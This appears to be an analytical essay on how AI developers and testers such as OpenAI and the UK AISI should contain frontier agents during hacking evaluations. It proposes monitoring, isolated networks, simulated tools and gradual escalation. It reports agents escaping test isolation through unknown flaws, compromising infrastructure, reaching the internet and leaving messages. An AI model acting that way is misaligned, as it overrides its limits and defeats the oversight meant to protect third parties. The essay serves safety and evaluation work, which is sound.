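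OpenAI (2026) was already imposing strict controls "at the cost of research velocity" when it first disclosed its role on July 21. It later paused reinforcement learning for models it intended to release and moved staff to security and alignment work. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. The company described the costs and delays as significant but gave no figure.

Some of the burden is permanent. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. For models of Astra's class, the monitoring requirement covers all tool use inside the company. OpenAI also monitors tool use in the public version of Astra and says this takes a significant amount of computing.

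Simpler precautions would have helped too. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. Running the model with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could reduce the rate by more than a factor of 100. But a developer who keeps all the usual protections will learn less about what an attacker could do after removing them. It is better to keep the protections that limit where the agent can act and remove only those that stop it from attempting the task.

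A pause in testing may not improve safety if the developer keeps the same release date, because the model then reaches users after fewer tests. Delaying the release as well avoids this, and the public only has to wait longer for the model.

Outside testers may face tighter rules. OpenAI promised to review how it approves requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and how it agrees on isolation, monitoring and conditions for stopping a test. That is reasonable after two accidents at outside organisations, but external testers already tend to have limited time and access, and further restrictions would make them more likely to miss a dangerous ability. AISI found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol using information about the safeguards that ordinary users never see. If the review made such access rarer, testing would be safer but cover less. Stricter isolation could protect third parties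 while still giving testers that information.

Carefully isolated tests are an alternative, but AISI's newest one suggests that they can take months to build and that the newest model may still pass them every time. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168.

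Isolation also made the network less realistic. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the network had no real users, cloud services or human defenders. Most organisations have all three, so the results don't show how often the same models would succeed against those organisations.

AISI made another configuration error in this test. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the models started with more access to the internal network than the institute had intended. This time the models had no internet access, so the error affected the measurement but no outside computers. Testers will keep making configuration errors, so a test is reasonably safe only if a single error isn't enough to let an agent escape.

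### What could take the place of water

Testers can make a boiler's failure nearly harmless by filling it with water, but they can't make an agent safe in quite the same way. Much of the danger comes from the agent's ability to find and exploit weaknesses, and a hacking test has to leave that ability intact.

Simulated tools are the nearest equivalent. The agent can attempt the whole attack without changing anything outside the simulation. But a tester can't be sure that the agent is as strongly tempted in a simulation as it would be in real work, especially if it recognises the simulation.

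An isolated network with real software makes a test more realistic, but a failure is harmless only if the isolation holds. OpenAI had tested its isolation before July, but the agents still got through it using flaws nobody knew about. Isolation may also become less adequate with each new model, since testers are trying to measure an ability that could defeat it.

For most purposes, it makes sense to test agents with simulated tools first, then on an isolated network with live monitoring. Tests on the open internet need a much stronger justification than the convenience of letting agents download their own tools.

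Testers could also borrow the rule that boiler pressure must rise gradually. The agents behind the Hugging Face incident had used exceptionally high reasoning effort, and many were working on tasks that might have had no solution. A tester could begin with solvable tasks and a small reasoning budget, then read the transcripts before making the tasks harder or raising the budget. This would take longer, and some behaviour would still appear only at the highest setting. But OpenAI's agents were already leaving messages and reaching the internet in May, when there was still time to stop and investigate.
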